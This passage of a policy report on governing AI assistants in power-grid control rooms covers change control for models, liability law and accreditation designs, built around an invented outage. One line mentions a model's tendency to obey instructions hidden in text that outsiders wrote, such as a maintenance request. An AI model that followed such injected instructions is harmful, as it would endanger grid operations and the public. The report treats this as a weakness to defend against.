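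The NRC proposed changes to the rule in July 2026. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let companies use calculated risks, such as the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, to show that a change passes the first two criteria. Companies could also change some evaluation methods without approval if the NRC had already approved their programme for testing those methods. These methods are engineering simulations, but the idea would also apply to AI assistants. The NRC would judge how a company establishes that a model is credible, instead of judging every model. It would still have to approve a tailored process for each method, because it thinks no generic process could cover them all.

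Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal was still pending in late October, when the NRC finalised a different rule, its first major change to reactor regulations under a 2025 executive order. gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) describes that rule. The NRC had 18 months from 23 May 2025 to finish the whole revision.

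### How the NRC treats AI in licensed plants

The NRC has mostly relied on its existing rules to regulate AI. It assessed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and reported in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient, though some areas might need clearer guidance. It repeated that conclusion on a page it updated in November 2026.

The Southwest Research Institute did the underlying analysis and found 71 guides with potential gaps, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The largest group covers periodic testing and monitoring and assumes that people do the work. The institute thought the guides on developing and controlling safety software were adequate for AI but might need supplements. It left open whether operators should keep training on tasks that an AI system has taken over. The regulations restrict the choice of method in a few areas. For emergency core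 cooling, for instance, they call for physics-based models, so a company could not simply substitute a learned one.

Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes an NRC official who saw few consensus standards for AI but called the industry's existing safety and engineering principles "a perfect starting point". But according to MeriTalk, a joint paper by the US, British and Canadian regulators described AI's rapid development as "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" that the nuclear industry follows. A plant could meet 50.59 with an assistant that changed once a year, but with one that changed every month, the company would need a much faster way to produce the required evidence.

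### The grid's baseline

The closest grid standard is CIP-010, which protects computer systems against unauthorised changes. For systems with a medium or high impact on the grid, a company records a *baseline* that includes the operating system, installed software and versions, open network ports and security patches. Before making a change that departs from the baseline, the company must authorise it and identify the security controls it could affect. Afterwards, it must confirm that those controls still work and update the baseline within 30 days. For high-impact systems, it must also test such changes beforehand and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

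A vendor can replace a remotely hosted model without changing anything in the baseline. Suppose the assistant in the control room is a small program, version 4.2, that sends alarms and questions to the vendor's servers and displays the answers. The baseline lists the program's version, the port it uses and the patches on the computer. If the vendor connects its servers to a new model, nothing on the company's own computers changes, so the next 35-day check finds no difference.

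If the model runs on the company's premises, updating it means copying a new file onto a server. The company would probably record the file as installed software, though it might argue that the file is only data. Even when CIP-010 clearly applies, it requires only security checks, as the other CIP standards do, and doesn't require the company to check the new model's advice.

Ampyx Cyber suggests that companies also ask, before any change to an AI tool, whether the change would expand what the tool can monitor, recommend or execute. For a new model version, it suggests keeping a record of the provider's name, the model's identifier and date, the release notes, the test results and the decision on whether to go back to the old version. A transmission company could do this without waiting for NERC to revise the standard, but it would first need to know that the model had changed.

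### The vendor replaces the model overnight

In the invented case, the vendor had moved the assistant to a newer model a month before the line B error. Suppose the switch happened overnight and the screen looked the same the next morning. Suppose also that the old model gave no recommendation when it had no outage data, while the new one treated every line as available. Each regulator would have handled the switch differently.

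| Approach | What has to happen before the switch | Who would know the next morning |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, with a plan that covers new models | The vendor runs the agreed tests and releases the model only if it passes | The vendor, and company staff who read the notice |
| FDA, without such a plan | The vendor applies for a new authorisation and waits | The vendor, the regulator and the company |
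| 10 CFR 50.59 | The company compares the change with the criteria and asks the regulator if any is met | The company's engineers; the regulator might learn only from a later summary |
| CIP-010, model on the vendor's servers | Nothing | Possibly only the vendor |
| CIP-010, model on the company's servers | The company authorises the change and considers its security controls | The company's computer staff |

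The FDA's approach would have been the most likely to prevent the error, but only if the agreed tests included emergencies with missing outage data.

The nuclear approach leaves the decision to engineers who are closer to the network and know how much depends on the outage schedule. But it assumes that the company makes its own changes. With a hosted model, the vendor makes them, and the company can't evaluate a change it hasn't heard about. The vendor might not know either. If its software requests "the latest version" from the model's developer, the developer can change the assistant's behaviour without the vendor doing anything.

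None of these approaches would reliably have informed the operator on duty, who needed the information most. An operator who had used the assistant for a year might have learned that it always gave a warning when data was missing, and taken the lack of one that afternoon to mean that the data was complete.

### A rule that could work

A grid regulator could borrow from all of these approaches. Since NERC cannot bind vendors, transmission companies would have to negotiate the necessary terms into their contracts with them.

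The company would first *pin* the model, which means that an exact, dated version stays in use until the customer agrees to switch. The approval should record that version along with the prompt, the settings, the data feeds, the permissions and the version of the run-time check. If the model runs on the company's premises, engineers can compute a *hash* of the model file, a short code that changes if any part of the file does. The operator's screen should show the version and the date of the last change.

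If the assistant runs on a hosted model, the company has to rely partly on the provider's word that the model has not changed. It could check by sending the assistant the same 50 questions every day, using questions that the approved version always answers the same way. If a replacement model answered each question differently 10% of the time, the company would have a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one changed answer on the first day. A changed answer would be a reason to call the vendor, though it would not show that the advice had got worse.

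The contract should require the vendor to give notice of any planned change, perhaps 60 days ahead, and immediate notice of any emergency change. The vendor needs similar notice from the model's developer. Developers often offer dated versions and announce when they will retire them. An approval should not outlast the model it covers, so the vendor needs enough notice to test a replacement before the old model is retired.

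The rule should also list the changes that reopen an approval. The list below adapts Ampyx Cyber's and adds changes to the network.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Layout or colours, with the same information on the screen | Record it |
| Model, prompt or effort setting | Run the full regression test |
| New data source, or a new format for an old one | Test the connection and every task that uses it; review security |
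| New line or substation, or new limits on existing lines | Update the network model and rerun the affected scenarios |
| New task, or permission to send commands | Apply for a new approval |
| Removal of a human approval step | Apply for a new approval |
| Urgent security fix | Run a short test before installation and the full test soon afterwards |

A *regression test* reruns a fixed set of cases to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. Here it would use simulated emergencies from the original approval, and the new version would have to meet the original limits. As in the original tests, the company should report each kind of error separately, because two versions can make the same number of errors but different kinds. If each version got 20 of 3,000 scenarios wrong, the old version's errors might all be incomplete alarm summaries, while the new version's might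 all be plans that use a line under maintenance.

Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, testers should run each scenario several times. They should also compare repeated runs of the old version to learn how much its answers vary when the software hasn't changed. Testers would add new scenarios after real incidents but keep the old ones, so that results stayed comparable from year to year.

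The company also needs to be able to return to the last approved version (*rollback*). This works only if that version is still available and compatible with the data feeds. The company should decide in advance what would prompt a rollback, for example a certain number of rejections by the run-time check, and staff should practise rolling back. If the developer has retired the old model, operators will have to work without the assistant, which is another reason for them to keep up their skills.

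Finally, the approval should expire, perhaps after two years, even if nobody has reported a change. Someone would then have to review the cumulative effect of many small changes. FERC's 2026 audits found one company that had operated above a registration threshold for more than a year because, according to Ampyx Cyber, it was waiting to connect every phase of its project before registering. An approval that a company reviewed only after "major" changes could similarly become outdated as the network gained one line at a time.

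### The cost of waiting

Pinning may make operators wait for security fixes and better models if their company must test every change. The delay to better models already happens in Europe, where some medical device makers keep their models fixed to avoid reassessment.

The delay for security fixes can be short. Many change only the software around the model, so a company can install them without changing the model. CIP-007 already gives companies up to 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or plan other protection. Ten simulators could run a regression test of 3,000 scenarios in about ten hours, although engineers would need longer to examine the failures. Some weaknesses are in the model itself, such as a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a maintenance request. While testing a replacement, the company could stop the assistant from reading text that outsiders wrote,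 or switch the assistant off.

Newer models are often better, but not at everything. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's overall index, but at high effort it guessed far more often than Gemini 4 Argon. The lower-ranked model could be the safer choice for an assistant that might lack outage data.

How long a company should wait before adopting a new model depends on the odds that the model is worse than the approved one. Suppose 100 control rooms handle 1,000 emergencies a year between them, and the approved assistant recommends a harmful plan in one of every 1,000. Suppose also that the new model would probably halve that rate but might raise it to one in 100, and that a month of use or testing would reveal which. Waiting a month for the tests would then be worthwhile if the chance of the higher rate were more than about 5%. Waiting therefore seems a reasonable precaution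 with an untested model.

If approval took a year instead, operators would lose a year's benefit from a good model. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of the bad outcome were more than 40%, assuming that an operator that switched at once would discover a bad model within a month and go back to the old one. A regulator that insists on pinned versions must therefore make retesting quick. It could approve the tests once and let operators switch to any model that passes them, with the results on file for its inspectors. If every new model required a new application, some operators would keep using an old one long after a safer one was available.

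## Who is liable when an approved recommendation causes harm

A regulator that tolerates one harmful action every ten years accepts that even a well-tested assistant will occasionally cut off supply to part of a city. Who bears the loss depends heavily on the sector. US grid law leaves most of it with the customers who lost power.

### Four separate consequences

The line B outage could lead to four kinds of proceeding. Each applies a different test, so they can reach different conclusions about the same events.

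A regulator can fine the transmission company for breaking a reliability standard, but the fine does not compensate customers who lost power. They have to sue for *damages*, and would normally have to prove *negligence*, meaning that the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person or company would have been. For defective products, the EU and most US states also have *strict liability*, under which careful work is no defence.

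An *indemnity* is one company's contractual promise to cover another's losses. It helps decide which company pays in the end, but it doesn't stop an injured outsider from suing either. An authority can also suspend or revoke a person's licence or certificate. The decision depends on how the person behaved, so an operator could lose a certificate over a near miss or keep it after a blackout.

### From the operator to the regulator

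Customers could sue the operator who approved the plan, but in practice they would sue the employer, which has far more money and which US law generally makes liable for mistakes staff make in the course of their work. The operator is more likely to lose their job or certificate than to be sued. NERC's certification rules allow discipline for wilful or repeated violations of the standards, among other things. Approving one wrong plan under pressure would probably not qualify, but a long record of approving plans within three seconds might.

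The transmission company pays any regulatory penalty because it is the registered entity. It is also the obvious company for customers to sue, since it runs the lines, employs the operator and chose the assistant.

The vendor's liability to the transmission company depends mainly on their contract. Anyone else who is harmed would have to prove that the vendor was negligent or that its product was defective, and US courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might count as one.

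Recent cases have been less favorable to AI vendors. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed job applicants to pursue discrimination claims against a hiring-software vendor as an agent of the employers that used its software. A California law in force since January 2026 also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The vendor in the invented case could still argue that the company failed to connect the outage schedule.

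The developer of the general-purpose model probably has no contract with the transmission company. US law also tends to protect the supplier of a component unless the component itself was defective or the supplier was substantially involved in integrating it into the product. The developer has a good defence if the assistant never received the outage record, but a weaker one if the record reached the model and it recommended line B anyway.

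An assessor that had tested the assistant could also be sued. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. In Europe, the notified body TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies have no general duty to inspect devices but must act on evidence that a device may break the rules. The court left liability to national law, and in 2021 a Paris appeals court found TÜV Rheinland negligent. An assessor of AI assistants would therefore want its certificate to state exactly what it had examined.

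Federal regulators are the hardest to sue because, although the United States accepts liability for many kinds of negligence by its employees, the *discretionary function exception* protects decisions that involve policy judgement. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the claimants blamed federal officials for certifying a Boeing 707 whose lavatory waste bin could not contain a fire. The officials had checked only a sample of the manufacturer's work. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that the choice to spot-check was a policy decision about how to use limited staff.

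*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) shows the limit of a regulator's protection from lawsuits. A baby caught polio from a vaccine, and his family alleged that officials had licensed it without receiving test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because an official has no discretion to ignore a specific mandatory rule. By the same reasoning, a regulator that chose to audit a sample of an assistant's test results would probably be protected. It might lose that protection if its own rules required results from 3,000 emergencies and it approved the assistant without them.

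That exception covers the federal government, but NERC is a private corporation. NERC's liability could depend on how courts view its public role. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that ERCOT, also a private corporation, has the state's sovereign immunity.

### Who pays for the line B outage

A utility's *tariff* is the document that sets its prices and terms of service. Once a regulator accepts the tariff, it binds customers much as a law would. Many tariffs exclude liability for service interruptions unless the utility was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. Gross negligence is far worse than an ordinary mistake and comes close to recklessness. FERC has accepted similar limits for several regional grid operators.

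Customers occasionally prove gross negligence. During New York City's blackout of July 1977, Consolidated Edison's control room operator failed to cut off some customers in time to keep power on for the rest. A grocery chain sued, a jury found the company grossly negligent, and the state's highest court upheld the verdict in *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981). But in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), the same court rejected a claim against the utility by a 77-year-old tenant who had fallen on dark stairs during that blackout. His landlord had bought the electricity for the stairs, and the court did not want to make a utility liable to everyone harmed by a citywide blackout. Customers who buy power from a local utility could face the same obstacle if they sued a separate transmission company.

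Wrongly approving one recommendation in the minutes after line A tripped would probably not be gross negligence, but using the assistant for a year after staff had warned that it lacked data on planned outages might be. Many customers would also face the *economic loss rule*, which generally prevents people from suing for negligence over lost money alone, such as a restaurant's missed sales.

The company can try to recover its own losses from the vendor, but software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. Suppose the cap is $400,000 (this and the amounts below are invented).

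| Loss | Amount | Who probably bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' spoiled goods, lost business and other losses | $20 million | Customers and their insurers |
| Damage to the transmission company's equipment | $3 million | The vendor up to $400,000, then the company or its insurer, and possibly customers through higher prices |
| Regulatory penalty | $1 million | Normally the company's shareholders |

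The companies would pay $4 million between them, and customers would bear $20 million. This split also affects how much testing anyone will pay for. Suppose a $300,000 programme of simulated emergencies would remove a 5% chance of this outage. It would prevent an expected $1.15 million in damage and customer losses, but would save the company only $180,000 on average and the vendor $20,000. Neither has a financial reason to buy it, even if they share the cost. Liability alone will probably not produce careful testing on the grid, which is an argument for requiring the tests directly.

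### In medicine, the route to market matters

A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice has to show that the doctor did not act as a reasonably careful doctor would have, and that this failure caused the injury. Following an approved AI tool's advice is relevant evidence, but it does not by itself determine whether the doctor was reasonably careful.

The *learned intermediary doctrine* gives the maker of the tool a defence that grid vendors would like to have. Under it, the maker of a prescription drug or device usually meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the clinician, who then decides what to tell the patient. The doctrine concerns warnings, so it doesn't excuse a faulty design. It may also be hard to show that a warning was adequate if an update changes the tool and the maker mentions the change only in revised instructions.

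FDA review can give a manufacturer a much stronger defence. Charles Riegel was injured when his doctor inflated a balloon catheter beyond the pressure on its label and it burst in his artery. The catheter had premarket approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that federal law blocks state claims that would hold such a device to a safety standard different from the FDA's. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements.

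The FDA had cleared Lora Lohr's pacemaker only as equivalent to an older device. When it failed, she needed emergency surgery, and in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) the Supreme Court let her claims proceed. The clearance had not required a particular safe design that a state claim could contradict. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 hours on a clearance.

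Most AI devices reach the market by clearance, so their makers mostly lack *Riegel*'s protection. Decision-support software that Congress exempted from the device rules also lacks it. The protection roughly matches the depth of the review, and a grid scheme could link the two in the same way even if it rejected full protection from liability.

### What jurors make of advice followed and refused

Researchers have tested how jurors might judge a professional who disagrees with an AI tool. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story involved no AI, compared with half when the AI had also missed the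 bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

Participants were more forgiving when they knew how often the AI was wrong. In the version where both had missed the bleeding, support for the patient fell from half to a third when participants were told what share of the AI's "all clear" results were wrong.

The order of work also mattered. A later experiment by the same research group gave 282 people a case in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist reached the wrong conclusion. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, even though the conclusion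 was the same.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues studied treatment instead of diagnosis in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). They analysed answers from 2,808 people in the United States and Germany, including 248 German doctors. They included the doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts and don't use malpractice juries. Each participant read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on chemotherapy dose, then rated on a seven-point scale whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

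When the AI had recommended the standard dose, US participants rated doctors who accepted it 5.45 on average and doctors who rejected it 4.74. The German doctors gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, all three groups judged acceptance and rejection about equally reasonable.

These participants read short written cases without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors, and nobody has published a comparable study of grid operators. Still, the results suggest that a dispatcher would face the most legal risk after rejecting conventional advice that later proved right. The line B plan looked conventional, so fear of blame would push operators to approve the kind of plan they most need to check. A company could reduce that pressure by recording the assistant's error rates for each task, so that an operator's lawyer could show them to a jury. It could also have operators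 write down their own plan before seeing the assistant's, when an emergency leaves time.

### Pilots, chart makers and reactors

US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and the final authority over it. Pilots can lose their certificates as a result, but manufacturers can still be liable. After the second 737 MAX crash, in Ethiopia in 2019, Boeing accepted sole liability for compensatory damages to the victims' families.

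In *Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive* (2016), a federal appeals court held that FAA certification of an aircraft engine did not by itself displace state product liability law. A vendor with an FAA certificate could therefore face a design claim that *Riegel* would block if the product were a medical device with premarket approval.

The closest precedent for an AI assistant may be *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a case about a printed flight chart. In 1973 a cargo aircraft hit a mountain near Cold Bay, Alaska, killing its crew of six. The crew had been using an approach chart from Jeppesen, a private publisher, which showed a procedure designed by the government. Jeppesen argued that any fault lay in the procedure, but a federal appeals court upheld its liability for a defective product. A court might likewise hold a control-room vendor liable if its tool turned a company's faulty outage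 list into a switching plan that caused harm.

Passengers on international flights rarely need to work out who was at fault for an accident. Under the Montreal Convention, the airline pays proven damages for death or injury regardless of fault, up to a limit that is currently about $200,000 per passenger. Above that limit, the airline must still pay unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. It can then seek compensation from the manufacturer.

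Nuclear law goes furthest in sparing victims from having to work out who is liable. Under the international conventions that many countries have joined, the plant's operator alone is liable to the public for a nuclear accident, even if a supplier caused it. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act achieves a similar result by extending the plant's insurance to anyone who may be liable, including suppliers. Private insurance pays the first $500 million, and the owners of all US reactors then contribute up to about $166 million per reactor.

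An AI vendor to a nuclear plant therefore faces little risk from public claims after a release of radiation. Victims know whom to claim from, but the threat of damages gives the vendor almost no reason to improve its product, so that incentive has to come from the NRC's control over the plant. Grid customers have no guaranteed fund to compensate them, and the vendor is still fairly safe from claims.

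### Europe makes software a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853, Council of the EU) counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), but the EU has corrected it.

Suppose the outage happened in a European city and involved an assistant sold after that date. A patient at home is injured when a ventilator stops, and wants compensation from the vendor. The patient must prove that the assistant was defective and caused the injury, but not that the vendor was careless. An assistant is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court would consider its reasonably foreseeable uses, so a "for information only" label might not help a vendor that knew operators consulted it in emergencies.

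Once the patient's claim looks plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant records, such as test results. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes a defect. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The vendor may rebut either presumption.

Several other rules bear directly on the invented case:

- The operator's approval of the plan does not reduce what the vendor owes the patient, because another person's mistake is no defence against an injured person.
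- The vendor can't rely on its contract with the transmission company to cap the patient's claim.
- The vendor remains responsible for defects that its own updates introduce, including the model change a month earlier.
- The patient can also claim from the model's developer if the model was a defective component. The developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the vendor's design.

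Whoever pays may seek a contribution from the others under national law. A vendor can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove that defence. Vendors of language models will probably try it, but an ordinary test would find an error such as recommending a line that is under maintenance.

Accreditation would have a lopsided effect under these rules. If a vendor breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage, the court presumes its product is defective. But meeting every requirement is not a defence unless compliance caused the defect.

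The directive is much more restrictive about losses, covering only death, injury, private data and property not used exclusively for professional purposes. A household might claim for ruined food, but a factory could not claim for a lost day's production, nor could the transmission company claim for its damaged equipment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about finance: JPMorgan leaves clients to bear losses caused by its AI agent, and the directive does not compensate them for lost money. The directive also excludes nuclear accidents that the conventions already cover.

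National parliaments have to turn the directive into law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. In the summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany passed its law on 8 October. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive doesn't by itself create claims against private companies, so people injured in a late country may have to rely on the old rules. National courts must interpret those rules in line with the new ones as far as possible.

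The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made negligence claims involving AI easier to prove. One parliamentary committee considered it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. According to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal and published the formal withdrawal that October. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims outside the product directive, such as the factory's.

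### Insurers and Congress

Holding a vendor liable does little for an injured person if the vendor can't pay, and insurers have become wary of covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. An ordinary business liability policy with these exclusions can leave out injuries and property damage linked to generative AI. In 2025 several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims.

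Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. Munich Re has offered it since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing a similar product in 2025. An accreditation scheme could help this market, since insurers can price the risk better with independent test results for a named version of a tool. A regulator could also require vendors to show that they have insurance for the accredited use, because a small vendor without it might close rather than pay a $20 million judgment.

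Members of Congress have made competing proposals on AI liability. The CLAIM Act, a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In September, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that others misuse or that go out of control (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). Senate negotiators have also discussed a draft that would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That duty concerns catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover a switching plan that blacked out part of a city.

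### A shield for some users' vendors

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, would take the opposite approach by protecting AI developers from civil liability for errors when a "learned professional" uses their product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a description of its training data, testing and limits. They would also have to tell professionals how it is known to fail. Developers would lose the protection if they engaged in reckless or wilful misconduct.

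Senator Cynthia Lummis, the bill's sponsor, argues that professionals should check a tool's output and answer for their advice. Her office's announcement, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), names doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers. This approach relies heavily on review by licensed people, who often miss errors even when they have had training.

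The bill would probably not cover the control room. It requires a professional with a licence or certificate from a federal or state authority, and NERC is a private body. The city's residents are also not the dispatcher's clients. If the bill did apply, a developer would have 30 days after releasing a new version to update its documents, and would keep its immunity for harm during that time. If the vendor had changed models 29 days before the outage, operators could have been using a tool whose published description was wrong, and the vendor would still have been immune.

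### Should accreditation protect anyone from suit?

Accreditation could come with similar protection, even without a law as broad as the RISE Act. Supporters of such protection can borrow the Supreme Court's argument in *Riegel* that a jury sees the person a device injured but not the people it helped. Suppose operators without the assistant would make ten errors that cause outages in 10,000 emergencies, and operators with it make one. Nobody notices the nine outages the assistant prevents, but the tenth ends up in court. A regulator can weigh all ten. It can also apply one standard across the country, whereas juries in different states might demand incompatible designs. Protection from lawsuits would also give vendors a reason to join a voluntary scheme and hand over their test data.

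One argument against a shield is that the accreditation review may not be rigorous enough to justify it. The protection in *Riegel* rests on intensive scrutiny of a product that stays largely the same, while a new accreditation body would judge software that changes often, with fewer staff and less experience than the FDA. Regulators also depend on what applicants tell them. A lawsuit can force a company to produce internal messages and records of failed tests that it never submitted, and a shield would remove that source of information.

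On the grid, the tariff already blocks most claims against the transmission company, and the discretionary function exception would protect a federal regulator that approved the assistant. If accreditation also protected the vendor, customers with $20 million in losses could have nobody left to sue. The vendor's expected saving from the $300,000 testing programme would also fall from $20,000 to almost nothing.

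A full shield for vendors therefore looks hard to justify unless something replaces the lost compensation, such as the insurance pool that nuclear plants have. It would be easier to defend a statute that presumes the accredited version's design is not defective but lets an injured person rebut this with evidence. This would strengthen the existing approach of US courts, which tend to treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a product is sound. The vendor would lose the presumption if it had changed the model without retesting, hidden a known fault or sold the assistant for a task outside the approval.

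The transmission company has a weaker claim to protection because it decides how operators use the assistant, and its tariff already shields it from most lawsuits. Accreditation should still help the company show that it chose the assistant carefully, but should not excuse it for leaving the assistant disconnected from the outage schedule.

Individual operators have the best claim to protection, because they don't choose the assistant and may be blamed whether they follow its advice or reject it. Aviation offers a model for protecting them without reducing anyone's compensation. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty if the violation did not involve a crime or an accident. A similar rule for dispatchers would protect their certificates when they reported a bad recommendation they had caught or nearly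 missed. It would also produce the near-miss reports that NERC does not now receive.

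## Who could run an accreditation scheme, and in what form

Lawsuits give neither the vendor nor the transmission company enough reason to pay for thorough testing, so somebody with authority would have to require it. The grid regulator could approve the assistant itself or authorise each company to use it. Private assessors could certify it, or a licensing board could treat it like a new practitioner. These designs would need different legal powers and catch different mistakes.

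### The regulator approves the tool

NERC has no authority over software vendors. Congress would have to give NERC, FERC or a new agency that power before it could copy the FDA's approach directly. NERC might not need that power if it put the duty on the companies that buy the software, because it can fine them. It already makes companies fill their real-time posts with certificate holders, and it could write a similar standard that bars them from using an unapproved assistant in real-time operations. FERC would have to accept the standard, and someone would still have to approve the assistants.

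That work would be expensive. The FDA once spent an average of 1,200 hours on each premarket approval. If 20 vendors each submitted four new versions a year and each version took that long to review, the regulator would need about 53 full-time reviewers. They would have to understand both language models and power systems, and few people do.

In return, one body would know every version in use and where it was running. If two control rooms reported that the assistant had recommended using a line under maintenance, the regulator could connect the reports and warn every other user the same day. This is the best reason to choose this design, because a rare fault is very hard to spot from inside one company.

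A regulator that accredited a vendor's AI assistant would be approving only what the vendor ships, so the assistant could pass every test and still fail in a control room where nobody had connected it to the outage schedule.

### The regulator authorises each company's use

Aviation authorities approve each airline's use of tablet software in the cockpit. NERC could similarly approve each grid operator's use of AI tools under a new reliability standard. This would probably not require a new law, because NERC already has authority over the companies that run the grid and certifies their control centres.

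*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) shows what such an approval could cover. It defines a deployment by its model, its data, the actions it can take, the human's role, its controls and its intended use. An authority would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality (harm to third parties), control and auditability. It would approve the deployment only if every score reached a threshold for that sector and country, so excellent records could not make up for a missing off switch. Nobody has shown that two assessors would give the same system the same score for alignment, and until someone does, the scores would look more precise than they are. The description of the deployment is useful even without the scores. To fill in the entry for data, the company in the invented case would have had to find out whether its assistant read the outage schedule.

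The regulator would therefore examine the combination of software, data, procedures and people that failed that afternoon, which neither a product approval nor a certificate covers.

Having each company run its own assessment would duplicate work. If 100 companies each ran a $300,000 programme of simulated emergencies, they would spend $30 million, much of it on asking the same questions about the same software. A small company might also lack the leverage to get answers. NERC's regional auditors would receive 100 separate files, each of which could look sound even if they all shared a fault.

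### Private assessors and their record

Under the third design, private firms test and certify assistants, and an accreditation body checks that the firms are competent. Companies could start this without a new law by demanding certificates when they buy an assistant. A NERC standard could later make the certificates compulsory. The vendor pays the assessor and passes the cost on to its customers.

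Private firms can hire specialists faster than a regulator can, and one certificate can serve every buyer. Private certification has worked for decades with electrical equipment, where a laboratory can repeat a test exactly. But an assessor who depends on a company for income may go easy on it, and two well-known failures show how that can happen.

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work. According to the inspector general of the US Transportation Department, by November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. The aircraft's new flight-control function, MCAS, could push the nose down repeatedly if a single sensor gave a faulty reading. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA engineers responsible for assessing it did not have complete information about the change. Two 737 MAX crashes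 killed 346 people. Investigators for the House transportation committee later published an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure".

Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work and must disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. That last reform would transfer directly to an AI assistant, because developers writing its safety case will be most tempted to assume that the operator will notice a bad recommendation. Congress kept delegation, though, and in September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the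 final certificates for individual aircraft.

TÜV Rheinland was the outside assessor, or notified body, for PIP, the French manufacturer in the breast implant scandal. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never inspected the business records or ordered tests of the implants. A patient who sued argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was using industrial silicone. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, when hundreds of thousands of women already had the implants.

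The EU responded by requiring surprise audits. Under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, notified bodies must carry out one at least every five years and test samples of the product. Experts from other member states and the Commission now help vet the notified bodies. The stricter rules also reduced certification capacity. Too few bodies qualified in time to recertify existing devices, so in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

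An assessor could run a simple surprise audit of a control-room assistant by disconnecting the outage feed from a test copy and checking whether the copy still recommended switching plans.

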